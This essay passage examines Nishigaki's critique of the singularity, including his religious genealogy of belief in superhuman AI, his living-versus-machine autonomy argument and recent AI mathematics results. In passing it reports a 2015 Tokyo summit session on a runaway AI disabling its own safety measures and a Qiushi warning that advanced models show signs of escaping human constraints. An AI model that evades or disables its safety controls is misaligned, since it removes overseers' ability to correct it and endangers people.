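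In this chapter, Nishigaki remarks that many brilliant computer scientists are of Jewish descent, citing Kurzweil and the founders of Google. The remark proves nothing, and the rest of his case doesn't depend on it. People of Jewish descent don't necessarily hold Jewish beliefs, and Kurzweil's parents took him to a Unitarian church. A few examples, without a comparison group, can't show what draws people to computing or transhumanism. Good came from a Polish Jewish family too, but that doesn't make his argument any stronger or weaker. The remark also echoes an old antisemitic stereotype that Jews as a group steer science, finance and culture. It reads worse because the chapter goes on to describe a chosen elite who worship money, even though Nishigaki traces the money-worship to Calvinism.

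### From Paul to American business

Nishigaki explains how the religion of a small people came to shape the world's technology. Paul's churches taught that whoever believes will be saved, which opened the faith to non-Jews. It also helped keep order in the Roman Empire, so Rome's rulers officially recognized it. In 325 the bishops at the Council of Nicaea adopted the doctrine of the Trinity as orthodox. Nishigaki thinks the doctrine suited the rulers because if the words of Jesus are the words of God, whoever preaches them has absolute authority. He also thinks it brings human beings and God close together, or even joins them. He sees this as the root of the confusion over whether AI is supposed to imitate human thought or rise above it.

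This claim has some basis. Athanasius, the bishop who did most to defend the Nicene creed, wrote that God became human so that humans might become divine. But the creed of 325 said that the Son is of one substance with the Father. The joining of a divine and a human nature in Jesus is a different doctrine, the incarnation, which bishops were still disputing at the Council of Chalcedon in 451. Neither doctrine makes preachers divine. Not all of Rome's rulers found the creed convenient, either. Constantius II spent much of his reign trying to replace it, and Athanasius went into exile five times under four emperors.

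The story then moves to the Enlightenment, when people who had feared God's punishment came to see themselves as rational individuals and worked towards a free and equal society and better science. Nishigaki treats this as the foundation of the belief in progress, which it surely was, but that belief was more religious in some thinkers than in others. The English chemist and minister Joseph Priestley thought progress was God's plan, while the French philosopher Condorcet looked forward to a time when it would free humanity from priests.

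Nishigaki turns last to the Calvinists and their doctrine of predestination, which holds that God has already decided whom to save. Under its influence, he says, success became the proof of salvation, and American-led globalisation has now produced a new faith in which the rich are the elect. Jesus helped the poor, but this faith saves people who already have money and whose businesses have the prestige of logic and science. The argument resembles the sociologist Max Weber's account of Protestantism and capitalism, though Weber was describing later believers who anxiously looked for signs that God had chosen them, not Calvin's own teaching. Even if Nishigaki's argument is right, it explains why people admire successful founders but not why they would expect a machine to outdo an engineer.

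Each of these steps has a rival explanation, and the errors add up over two thousand years. A direct test would compare people who know the same amount about technology and check whether those from Jewish or Christian backgrounds are more likely to expect a singularity. Yamamoto's summary includes no such comparison, and Geraci has some evidence against the link. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers with a circulation of more than 385,000, ran a special report on the singularity. Most of the contributors accepted that the brain is a computer and that a machine could in principle equal it, but they thought this was at least centuries away, even though most of them presumably grew up among the same religious ideas as Kurzweil.

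### AI as an oracle

Nishigaki's political conclusion is better than the history that leads up to it. He argues that because AI is a machine, somebody can adjust it in secret. If the people who control it presented it as a subject with a mind of its own and got the public to accept its output as the word of a god, he writes, that would be a skilful form of religious domination for the twenty-first century. The controllers could get what they wanted, and nobody would clearly be responsible. He also warns that a religion that began as a help to the poor and oppressed later served people who destroyed cultures around the world and exploited their people.

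Yamamoto points out that nobody has to plan this. AI systems are already used in credit scoring and in predicting which offenders will reoffend. They can reproduce the prejudices in their data, and people who treat the output as an oracle's will not think to question it.

Belief in oracles doesn't depend on monotheism either. Nishigaki's word, *shintaku*, is the ordinary Japanese term for a message from a deity. In a famous Japanese case from 769, an oracle of the god Hachiman at Usa promised the country peace if the monk Dōkyō, a favourite of the reigning empress, took the throne. The court sent an official, Wake no Kiyomaro, to check. He returned with the opposite message, and the empress banished him. The anthropologist Webb Keane directly compares oracles with AI. New Books Network's *Webb Keane, "Animals, Robots, Gods"* notes that people propitiated oracles before they consulted ChatGPT.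 University of Michigan's *Worshiping at the Altar of AI* (2025) reports that Keane likens the rise of AI to reverence for a new religion, and urges people not to treat it as an infallible authority.

A reader can reject the claims about Paul and Nicaea and still accept Nishigaki's warning, which also doesn't depend on the singularity being an illusion. Nishigaki would have more reason to worry if Kurzweil turned out to be right about machines' abilities. A machine that is often wrong makes a poor oracle because people notice its mistakes, but they stop checking one that is nearly always right. Whoever can secretly alter the few remaining answers then gains a great deal of power.

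### The 2026 restatement

In a May 2026 Asahi GLOBE+ interview about children and digital technology, *リンゴが何にも言わなくても* ("Even If the Apple Says Nothing"), Nishigaki again linked computing to monotheism. He said that computers began and developed in the West against the background of the Jewish and Christian worldview, in which one God made humanity and the universe and an intelligence higher than ours exists. He described the computer as an attempt to create such a superhuman being. The Greeks, he said, contributed the belief that the world consists of logic, and therefore that a computer can represent human thought and that thinking is the same as processing information.

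He doubts this last part, citing a hit song from just after the war in which the singer knows how an apple feels although the apple says nothing. By scientific logic apples have no feelings, but people understood the line the first time they heard it because they have the imagination to grasp a metaphor.

The short interview about education understandably omits the chosen people, Nicaea and Calvin, but it broadens the thesis. *AI Genron* applied it to transhumanism and the pursuit of absolute knowledge through AI, while the interview extends it to the computer itself. The broader claim is harder to defend, because people had practical reasons to build early computing machines that did not require belief in an intelligence higher than ours. Herman Hollerith built his tabulating machines to count the American census of 1890, and the US Army paid for the early electronic computer ENIAC because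 it needed artillery tables.

The interview also weakens the part of Nishigaki's argument about logic. He says generative AI merely computes plausible sentences from statistics on a vast body of text. If so, the most successful AI yet built doesn't rest on the belief that the world consists of logic. He could still say its makers treat thought as information processing, but an atheist or a Buddhist can hold that view as easily as a Christian.

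His practical advice fits the oracle warning. He advises people to use AI for things they can judge for themselves, such as a forgotten Chinese character or a check of their written English. The rule is too strict if "judge" means being able to do the task unaided, since a mathematician can often check a proof that she would never have found. It also rules out most of what AI might do for a patient with a question about a rare disease. But someone who follows it will not mistake the machine for a god. Nishigaki published a book the same month, *AI人類学* ("AI Anthropology"), whose opening chapter covers the singularity hypothesis and large language models, among other topics, according to the National Diet Library's catalogue.

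### Salvation or the end of the world

Nishigaki's argument is only loosely eschatological, although people who call the singularity religious usually mean that it is an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of history and the final fate of humanity. His argument includes God's plan of salvation, but it also includes creation, which concerns the beginning of the world, logos, which concerns its order, and election, which concerns who has authority in it. In Yamamoto's summary, Nishigaki says almost nothing about a last day. He mainly tries to explain why anyone would believe in an intelligence above the human one. His explanation therefore addresses Kurzweil's claim about ability and has little to do with the claims about the date or the merger of people and machines.

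Geraci calls the ideas of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec "Apocalyptic AI" because they closely parallel ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation. In those texts, good people suffer under evil, and God is about to defeat it and found a new kingdom where the saved will live forever in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil almost entirely reject God but keep the story, with evolution in God's place. By contrast, Good's 1965 argument about an intelligence explosion has hardly any of these features.

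| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good's argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is wrong with the present | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit what we can learn, then die | Nothing that the argument uses |
| What brings the change | God | The evolution of technology | Machines that design better machines |
| Why it must come | It is God's plan | Progress follows a law | It need not, unless somebody builds the first machine |
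| What people gain | Glorified bodies in a new kingdom | Uploaded minds in virtual bodies | Nothing certain |
| The dead | God raises them | Computers replicate them | Not mentioned |

Eschatology therefore describes the merger claim well, along with Kurzweil's belief that the whole universe will eventually "wake up", but it is a poor description of the claim that machines will improve themselves. Geraci's parallels also hide differences. For example, God judges people before saving them, while Kurzweil would include everyone. The American theologian Michael Horton (2026), in *AI: A Systematic Theology of a Neo-Gnostic Movement*, complains that the movement pillages the Christian story of creation, fall and redemption to make a "radically anti-Christian alternative". Ganascia had already used the Gnostic label. An idea can descend from Christianity and still contradict it, but Horton's complaint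 counts against treating transhumanism as Christianity under another name.

Geraci also admits that nobody could have predicted mind uploading from a study of ancient Christianity. The connection is visible only in hindsight, and people who look for resemblances in hindsight will usually find some. In a few cases, though, the connection is explicit. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) describes lectures by the investor Peter Thiel, who reinterprets the Antichrist of the New Testament as a force that blocks the way to a transhumanist heaven on earth.

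The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, offers a way to connect Nishigaki's absolute knowledge with the end of the world. Moynihan identifies a specifically Christian conviction that history is the perfecting of mind, that this perfection is inevitable or close, and that its arrival may endanger everything human. He thinks that more general resemblances to the apocalypse are by now a trite observation, and that many cultures have such beliefs. The Greek word for "perfect", *teleios*, is related to the words for "end" and "die", and Moynihan finds the same overlap in Sanskrit, Pali and Arabic. Christian thinkers applied the idea to the whole of history. The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin came to believe during and after the First World War that technology was building a planetary brain, and that its completion would require the death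 of the old humanity. On this view, someone who wants to perfect intelligence is already thinking about the end, which would make Nishigaki's theme more eschatological than it looks.

### Believers without the background

If monotheism makes people receptive to the singularity, people in non-monotheistic cultures should be less receptive, and Geraci thinks Japan does differ in this way. In Shinto, *kami*, or sacred power, can be present in trees, rocks and things people make. Shinto priests sometimes performed rites when factories installed their first industrial robots, and in 1928 some visitors prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha, but in his Buddhism everything has it, and he said we cannot be sure that a robot will ever be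 conscious.

None of this involves leaving the body behind or replacing humanity. But Geraci's evidence is about how the Japanese welcome robots, and gives little indication of whether they would believe a forecast of runaway intelligence. He himself asks for considerably more data. Many Japanese soon took an interest in the forecast. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), from the advertising company Dentsu's magazine Dentsu-ho, reports on a "Singularity Summit" that *WIRED Japan* held in Tokyo that September with the economy ministry as co-host. Tickets sold out, and more than 600 people filled the venue and an extra one that the organisers had hurriedly added.

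Matsuda was there to introduce Motoaki Saito, whose company had built supercomputers in months. Matsuda hoped these machines would let Japan "turn the tables" on its competitors. Participants in another session considered whether a runaway AI might disable all its own safety measures. According to Dentsu-ho, they concluded that humanity could not rely on AI as a successor, because artificial things are less resilient than living ones and would probably perish. In a later discussion for the same magazine, Matsuda, the economist Tomohiro Inoue and others treated the singularity as a matter of "exponential thinking" and asked how Japanese companies could use it to succeed abroad. Dentsu-ho billed them as the country's leading "Singularity theorists". After ChatGPT's release, the Kyoto philosopher Yasuo Deguchi discussed AI and well-being at work with researchers from Hitachi, who published the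 conversation as *シンギュラリティはもう来ている* ("The Singularity Is Already Here"), a title that gives the singularity little apocalyptic meaning.

Matsuda is only a partial counterexample to Nishigaki, because he got the thesis from Kurzweil and his own argument from the exhaustion of fossil fuels is also apocalyptic in form. But he does show that someone can find the idea convincing without a Jewish or Christian upbringing. Nishigaki can still say that the idea came from Jewish and Christian thought, but not that believing it depends on that background.

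A more recent example is "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", published in November 2026 in Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, whose members have to be atheists. It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A defender of Nishigaki could cite the German philosopher Karl Löwith, who had taught in Sendai before the war and argued in 1949 that Marxism is itself a Jewish and Christian story of salvation in disguise. But if both the Chinese Communist Party and a Japanese astrophysicist count as heirs of monotheism, so does almost every educated person alive, and that background can no longer explain why some of them believe in the singularity and others don't.

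Buddhism also has a last age. According to a doctrine widespread in East Asia, the Buddha's teaching passes through the ages of the true law and the semblance of the law, and then declines into *mappō*, the age of the final law, when people can no longer reach enlightenment by their own efforts. Many Japanese believed that this age began in 1052. The future buddha Maitreya will come to teach again, 5.67 billion years after the last buddha's death by the traditional Japanese reckoning. People can therefore expect an end to the present order, and a saviour after it, without believing in a creator. *Mappō* is a doctrine of decline, however, so it cannot be the source of Kurzweil's rising curves, and Nishigaki might reasonably say that the monotheists supplied the upward direction. In *Artificial Religion*, the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2026) traces ideas about AI both to Western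 religious culture and to aspirations that people have everywhere.

### Whether the origin matters

Even if Nishigaki were right about every step from Paul to Calvin, it would not follow that machines will fail to overtake people. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in something like a single atom, was a Catholic priest, and Fred Hoyle, who coined the name "Big Bang", thought the theory owed part of its appeal to the Book of Genesis. Hoyle may have been right about the appeal, but in 1965 radio astronomers announced that they had found the radiation left over from the hot early universe, which was evidence for the theory regardless of Lemaître's religion.

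The best reply is that we can use a belief's origin to judge how much the belief is worth as evidence. Suppose that people who grew up with stories of salvation have a 60% chance of predicting a singularity if one is coming, and the same 60% chance if it isn't. Their prediction should then leave our odds unchanged. If the chance were 60% when a singularity is coming and 20% when it isn't, their prediction would triple the odds. A successful history of the idea could show that believers are in the first case. It would then explain why they believed more than the evidence supported, as Kurzweil did in 2005, when he was confident about immortality and the fate of the universe on the basis of some charts of computing power.

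This reply can only remove a reason to believe the thesis, not provide evidence against it, and it does not affect Good's argument or the test results of actual machines. It also applies much better to some parts of the thesis than to others. An inherited hope of salvation should make people overestimate AI, but nearly everyone whose forecasts Todd scored had underestimated it, so there was no excess belief about AI's abilities for religion to explain. Belief in the resurrection of the dead still goes far beyond the evidence, and an inherited hope is a very plausible explanation for it.

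Moynihan comes to a similar view through an older debate. Löwith had argued that the modern idea of progress is illegitimate because it is only secularized Christian eschatology. Moynihan calls this kind of attack "genealogical undermining", and Nishigaki's chapter is a late example of it. Hans Blumenberg replied to Löwith in 1964 that the idea of progress was not taken from theology. In his account, as the expected end of the world repeatedly failed to arrive, people gradually began to think of history as something they made themselves, through accumulating inventions and discoveries. But Christianity had taught them to expect an answer to every question, including what history is for. To answer that question, they stretched the idea of progress further than it could reasonably go.

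Blumenberg's version is more useful than Löwith's because it separates the sound part of an idea from the part that has been stretched too far. Moynihan applies it to AI. He says religious echoes are a reason for vigilance, but not a reason to think the risks unreal. He also distinguishes extinction from apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends it and leaves a universe in which nobody values anything. The warning in Qiushi is about extinction and contains no promise of anything better afterwards. Moynihan does distrust the hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would settle all human questions for good, because he doesn't think history has a final answer to find. The same suspicion would apply to Kurzweil's awakened universe and to Matsuda's choice between a second stone age and the superhuman. It wouldn't apply to a forecast that machines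 will write most software, which a company can check by measuring how much of its own software machines wrote.

If descent from monotheism discredited an idea, it would count against Nishigaki's own position too. Yamamoto explains that Nishigaki wants to base our understanding of AI on the philosophical tradition that began with Kant, who held that we can know the world only as it appears to us. Kant's parents were devout Lutherans. The belief that no machine could ever have what humans have is also the theological objection that Turing set out to answer in 1950. Nishigaki's version differs because he attributes this special quality to every living thing, not just to human souls, and supports it with an argument about autonomy that mentions no god. He would rightly expect his critics to address that argument rather than the religious background of his ideas.

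## Nishigaki's distinction between living things and machines

Nishigaki's argument about autonomy comes from fundamental informatics (*kiso jōhōgaku*), the theory he developed after moving from computer engineering to the humanities. He explains his motive in *基礎情報学の射程* ("The Range of Fundamental Informatics"), writing that even able graduate students in the field could not tell him clearly what information is or how to measure it. He also asked whether it makes sense to say, as people do, that a book was thick but gave them little information.

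Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, measured the information in a message by how improbable the message is, leaving out its meaning. By this measure, a page of random letters contains more information than a page of a novel, because the next letter is harder to guess. Nishigaki instead starts from meaning. In slides for a 2012 talk at the National Institute of Informatics, he defines life information as whatever has value or meaning for a living thing. Social information expresses that meaning in symbols, and mechanical information is what remains when people attend only to the symbols. In the 2026 Asahi interview, he remarked that a small child who says "I'm hungry" is speaking from a bodily need. In his terms, the hunger is life information, the sentence is social information, and a phone that records the sentence stores mechanical information.

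Shigeo Kawashima, who works in the same tradition, thinks belief in the singularity depends on treating two kinds of information as one. In *The Ethics of Future Technologies*, he argues that since the 1940s people have used the same word for Shannon's quantity and for what matters to an organism's survival. Animals and computers then both look like devices that take in, process and output information, so Kurzweil can compare a brain with a processor by speed alone. Kawashima expects such forecasts to recur for as long as people think this way. He also wrote the commentary to a Japanese translation of a book by Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher who gives moral value to everything that can be described as information, including computers. Kawashima notes that even Floridi denies that computers handle meaningful information.

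### Closed and autonomous, open and heteronomous

Fundamental informatics takes its concept of life from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what a cell does. Reactions inside the cell make its membrane, which holds the ingredients together so that the reactions can continue. The cell therefore keeps producing itself, unlike a car factory, which produces cars.

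Its other main source is second-order cybernetics. The original cybernetics of the 1940s studied feedback in animals and machines from the outside, as an engineer would. The second-order version, developed mainly by the physicist Heinz von Foerster, includes the observer in the theory, since whoever describes a living system is a living system too. Hashimoto (2011), in *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*, connects the two theories with the idea of an "informationally closed system". A frog, for example, takes in food and light from its surroundings, but the light has no built-in meaning such as "fly". The frog's own organisation determines what the light means to it.

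Akira Kato has applied the theory to politics in a rereading of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which opens with the claim that human art can make an artificial animal, with a spring for a heart and strings for nerves. Nishigaki denies that such an animal would be alive, however well it worked. Yamamoto sets out his reasons as follows:

1. A machine is heteronomous, because somebody outside it sets the rules by which it operates.
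2. It is also open, because an outsider can observe those rules.
3. A living thing is autonomous, because it changes its own rules to suit its surroundings.
4. It does so according to further rules, or meta-rules, and these change as well.
5. A living thing is closed, because nobody outside can observe or predict how its meta-rules change. Nobody can therefore fully predict what it will do.

Suppose a dog runs to the door whenever the bell rings. After a week of false alarms it stops, so it has changed a rule. The number of false alarms it tolerates depends on a meta-rule, which may itself change as the dog grows old or anxious. Nishigaki concedes that an AI's changes may also be very hard to follow in practice, but says an observer could follow them in principle.

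Nishigaki defines autonomy much more narrowly than engineers do. Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University, expects tools to give way to "autonomous general-purpose AI". He defines this in *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social Change Brought About by the Coexistence of People and AI") as AI that has a purpose, understands its situation and chooses suitable actions without detailed instructions. Nishigaki could accept Kurihara's whole forecast and still call such AI heteronomous if somebody outside it had supplied its purpose.

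Kawashima allows machines more than Nishigaki's contrast might suggest. He finds logical reasoning, learning, self-copying and the working of neurons in both humans and machines, and gives the spam filter as an example of a machine that learns. Both also have homeostasis, the ability to keep a condition steady: a body holds its temperature near 36 degrees, and a refrigerator does something similar. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby even called his homeostat, four linked boxes that recovered their balance when disturbed, "alive". Kawashima gives humans and machines half a mark each for autonomy, because the word means different things in the two cases. He reserves only autopoiesis for humans, on the ground that no existing machine has it. This leaves open whether somebody could build one that does.

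Kaori Ishida relies heavily on Nishigaki, but she defines autonomy as the ability to deal with a problem alone. She argues that a machine follows a framework that people laid down beforehand, so it will always meet problems it can't handle. In her view, deep learning only raises the probability of a right answer, so its autonomy is "pseudo-autonomy". Her definition is easier to test than Nishigaki's, but it gives the argument weaker support. Living things also meet problems they can't handle, such as a moth drawn to a lamp, and programming agents now routinely work around errors that nobody specified in advance.

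### Rules that nobody wrote

The networks behind ChatGPT and its successors are an awkward case for Nishigaki's distinction because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that no person chose. Engineers choose the training text and write the program that adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions.

In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a neural network that had learned to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 on reaching 113, as hours do on a clock. The network had learned to represent the numbers as angles and combine them with the trigonometric identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Nobody had programmed this rule into the network, so the researchers had to discover it, as a biologist discovers how a cell divides.

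Large models routinely surprise their developers. In slides for Japan's communications ministry, the Kyoto philosopher Yasuo Deguchi calls AI an "Oops-it's-here technology". It performs better than its developers expected, and sooner, and it arrived before anyone understood its mechanism. Premise 1 therefore needs amending, because engineers set the rules for making the rules, and the rules themselves come from the data.

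Nishigaki can accept the amendment because he always placed autonomy at the level of meta-rules. Some facts also support his position. Nanda's group did eventually work out the rule. Engineers can save a model, restart it from the same state and trace the calculation number by number, which nobody can do with a dog. Most language models stop changing their weights once training ends, so in an ordinary conversation they change fewer of their own rules than the dog does.

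| | Where its rules come from | Whether it changes them in use | Whether an outsider can follow the changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | The maker | No | There are none |
| Spam filter that learns | The maker's method and the user's mail | Yes | Yes |
| Large language model | The maker's method and a vast body of text | Usually not its weights | In training, number by number, but mostly without understanding them |
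| Dog | Genes, growth and experience | Yes | Not in practice, and on Nishigaki's view not in principle |

The weakness is in the last row. A dog learns through changes in its nerve cells, and people can observe nerve cells. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, though they still can't predict everything the worm does. If being hard to predict makes a system closed, then a large language model is closed too. If a system is closed only when predicting it is impossible in principle, Nishigaki needs to explain why no observer could ever follow the changes in a worm.

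Nishigaki's reason is that brain scientists observe the mind from outside and so describe only one aspect of it. This is plausible for experience, because no one can learn what pain feels like from a wiring diagram. But premise 5 is about predicting behaviour, and a scientist might predict which way a worm will turn without knowing anything about its feelings.

The idea of rules from "outside" is also unclear. The dog didn't choose its genes, and natural selection shaped the way it learns. Autopoiesis gives Nishigaki a better answer, since the dog builds and repairs its own body and the language model doesn't make its own chips. That difference is real, but it doesn't show which would be the better engineer. Nishigaki can't conclude from heteronomy that the 2045 thesis fails unless he also assumes that a system can't outdo the people who set its rules, and chess programs have been beating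 their programmers for decades.

### One fish under two names

In 2012, Google researchers trained a neural network on ten million unlabeled stills from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats' faces. Enthusiasts concluded that AI had begun to learn human concepts on its own. Nishigaki replied that the network had sorted patterns in a way that happened to match how people sort them.

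Nishigaki's counterexample is yellowtail, a single species that Japanese supermarkets sell as *hamachi* when farmed and *buri* when wild. A person who has these two concepts knows more than outward differences. A network that groups pictures by appearance could therefore match our categories for cats and dogs without forming concepts.

This was a fair criticism of the cat network, which had no way of learning that cats purr or that people keep them as pets. But a person who had seen only photographs wouldn't know *hamachi* from *buri* either. People learn the difference from labels and from other people, so the example shows that pictures alone are not enough to teach it. Language models learn from text, where such differences appear, and can explain what the two names mean and why the prices differ. Nishigaki might answer that the model still has only symbols and not what they stand for,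 but that is a different objection, which Arai develops.

### Copied brains and linked machines

Nishigaki argues that Kurzweil contradicts himself by hoping to reach absolute knowledge through copying an imperfect human brain. This charge also rests on Nishigaki's point about the observer. Seen from outside, the brain appears to produce the mind, so copying the brain seems enough to reproduce the mind. Nishigaki thinks this mistakes one aspect of the mind for the whole. But the charge of contradiction does not apply to anyone who predicts only that machines will be better than people at science, without promising absolute knowledge.

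Ishida argues against the idea that AI could surpass people just by having more practical knowledge, the kind living things use to survive. Practical knowledge is vague, she says, and when people write it into a computer, statements that are sensible separately can contradict each other. For example, "keep children away from knives" and "let children help with the cooking" are both good advice. Contradictions like this did cause problems in the expert systems of the 1980s, which stored knowledge as explicit rules. But a language model doesn't store its knowledge as a list of statements that must all be consistent, and it can usually identify which advice suits a three-year-old.

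She also makes her own argument from logic. Computers run on logic circuits, and logicians have never achieved their old aim of a language that can state everything in the universe. She concludes that the singularity is impossible in principle until they do. But the circuits only carry out the arithmetic, and a weather model can simulate a typhoon on them without anyone having described the typhoon in a logical language. Humans have no complete logical language either, so a machine could surpass them without one.

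Nishigaki takes more seriously the idea that many specialised AIs, linked through the cloud, might together amount to a general one. According to Yamamoto, he thinks such a network could come closer to strong AI than any single machine. He still denies that it would surpass human intelligence, because people describe how it operates, so it remains heteronomous. He adds that nothing guarantees it would reach absolute knowledge. That is true, but it doesn't rule out the network knowing more than any individual, since the members of a university together know far more than any one of them without any guarantee of absolute knowledge.

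### Possibilities fixed in advance

Nishigaki's most ambitious argument draws on the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux. Nishigaki says that most AI researchers are naive realists, who assume that the world exists objectively and that we are simply in it. Philosophers since Kant have mostly rejected this. Meillassoux calls their position correlationism, the view that we can never get outside the relation between our thinking and the world. In his own "speculative realism", he tries to get outside it. He argues that the world is the way it is independently of us and for no reason, so even the laws of nature could have been otherwise and might change. Nishigaki examines this as a possible philosophical foundation for AI.

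Nishigaki takes from Meillassoux a distinction between two kinds of possibility. Meillassoux calls the six possible results of a die roll potentialities, because the complete list exists before the roll. Virtuality is the emergence of something that was on no list, as if the die grew a seventh face. Nishigaki says machines work only with potentialities. They build a probability model from past data and use it to produce answers. Living things, he argues, can deal with situations that nobody has met before, and the origin of life was a case of virtuality. In his view, living things exist in a time that passes moment by moment and can't be repeated. He concludes that AI will not surpass human beings as long as it runs on algorithms.

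A language model does choose from a fixed list. If the list has 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 pieces, and all of them were possible before the model wrote anything. The same is true of haiku. A haiku has 17 sounds, and Japanese has roughly 100 to choose from, so there are about 10³⁴ possible haiku. Bashō's poem about the frog and the old pond was one of them before he was born. If the poem was still new when he wrote it, then a fixed vocabulary doesn't prevent a machine's text from being new.

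Meillassoux's philosophy also doesn't favour living things. If the laws of nature can change without reason, they can do so in silicon as well as in cells. Nor does Nishigaki end up as a speculative realist. He decides that correlationism, with neo-cybernetics (his collective name for autopoiesis, second-order cybernetics and related theories), gives AI a better foundation. On this view, even a statement about what happened before there were people is a scientific hypothesis, part of a "story about the world" that most scientists currently believe. But then the claim that life once brought new laws into being belongs to such a story too, and it can hardly prove what machines will never do. (Ishida reports this part of the book differently. She uses "speculative realism" for the view that the universe appears as it does because people see it that way, which is close to what Meillassoux was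 attacking.)

Nishigaki also takes from Meillassoux the idea that a living thing can die in two ways. It survives by ignoring most of the flow of matter around it and selecting what is important. It dies if its interest shrinks to nothing, or if its interest spreads until the self dissolves. Nishigaki thinks the modern appetite for ever more knowledge, including AI, leads towards the second death. This prediction is vague, but it describes a danger for people who have more information than they can use.

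### Past data and the mathematics of 2026

In the May 2026 interview, Nishigaki restated the argument about novelty without referring to Meillassoux. He said that human thinking is a series of abductions, which is how people cope with entirely new situations. The decisive difference, in his view, is that AI relies only on past data.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced abduction as a third form of inference alongside deduction and induction. It moves from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. In Nishigaki's example, someone finds the ground wet in the morning and infers that it rained overnight. But a neighbour may have watered the ground, or a pipe may have leaked.

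Computers have long been able to choose between these explanations. Suppose that rain is 30% likely on a given night, watering 5% and a leak 1%, and that any of them would certainly wet the ground. Once the ground is wet, the odds are 30 to 5 to 1, so rain is the best explanation. If the street outside is dry, which would happen only one time in a hundred if it had rained, the odds become 0.3 to 5 to 1, and watering is the best explanation, with a probability of about 79%. Nishigaki could object that a person had to think of the three causes first. This is his point about lists again, and it was correct about the old diagnostic programs. But a language model can suggest dew without anyone having put it on a list. Similarly, when a test fails, a programming agent guesses at a cause, changes the code and runs the test again.

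The claim that machines learn from "only past data" separates them from people only if it means that a machine can't go beyond what its data contain. If it just means that everything the machine learned from already existed, the same is true of human experience, which Nishigaki says supports abduction. Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a machine can go beyond its data, because no past data contain the answers.

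On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...". Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in "New Math from OpenAI" that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about one problem in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (November 2026) in "...and the proof is checked in Lean".

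Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture implies two other famous conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025. "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (OpenAI, October 2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its translation into Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, to the next day.

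On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the equations for the carriers of the strong nuclear force are well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, as Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) explains in "I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution". In November the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was proved with AI. It describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

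These results refute the claim that AI can't go beyond its data, if that claim is meant as a limit on what AI can achieve. A defender might say that the proofs recombine existing ideas. Kurihara holds a similar view, that AI can't create new ideas from nothing, though he also expects that it may one day make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. This defence has some support. In "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), the five outside experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof complained that it didn't properly credit the earlier human work on which it rests. But mathematicians also make this complaint about each other, and their proofs build on earlier work too.

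Nishigaki could use Meillassoux to argue that a theorem follows from its axioms, so it was always one of the existing possibilities and its proof is only a potentiality. In that case no one's mathematics could show virtuality, not even Riemann's, and the distinction between living things and machines would no longer depend on who is better at mathematics.

The results are weaker evidence about abduction, since a finished proof is deduction. Finding one does take something like abduction, because a mathematician has to guess an intermediate statement that would make the theorem follow, then check whether it is true. But a wrong guess in mathematics eventually fails that check. The causes of a war or an illness are harder to settle, so success with proofs doesn't guarantee success there.

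Nishigaki also made a point about abduction that is separate from the mathematics. People's experiences differ, so they come up with different explanations, and he thinks democracy depends on comparing these until people find the best answer for the time being. If millions of people ask the same few models why the ground is wet, they may get better answers on average but fewer different explanations.

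### Who chose the problems

Nishigaki's best reply would be that people set the goals and judged the results. People posed the conjectures and designed Lean. OpenAI's staff decided to give the model thousands of problems, and outside experts decided whether to accept the Yang–Mills proof. On this account, the model is a heteronomous system that did exactly what its users asked, and did it extremely well.

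That is accurate for the October manuscripts and preserves his distinction, but it gives up the claim about ability. A machine that answers our hardest questions has surpassed us at answering them, no matter who asked them. Many good mathematicians work on problems set by a supervisor or a predecessor, and nobody calls them heteronomous for it. Judging is also changing, because Lean can check a proof without understanding what it is for once people have agreed on the exact statement of the theorem. People still have to decide which statements are worth proving, and whether a machine could come to care about that is a question about its desires rather than its intelligence.

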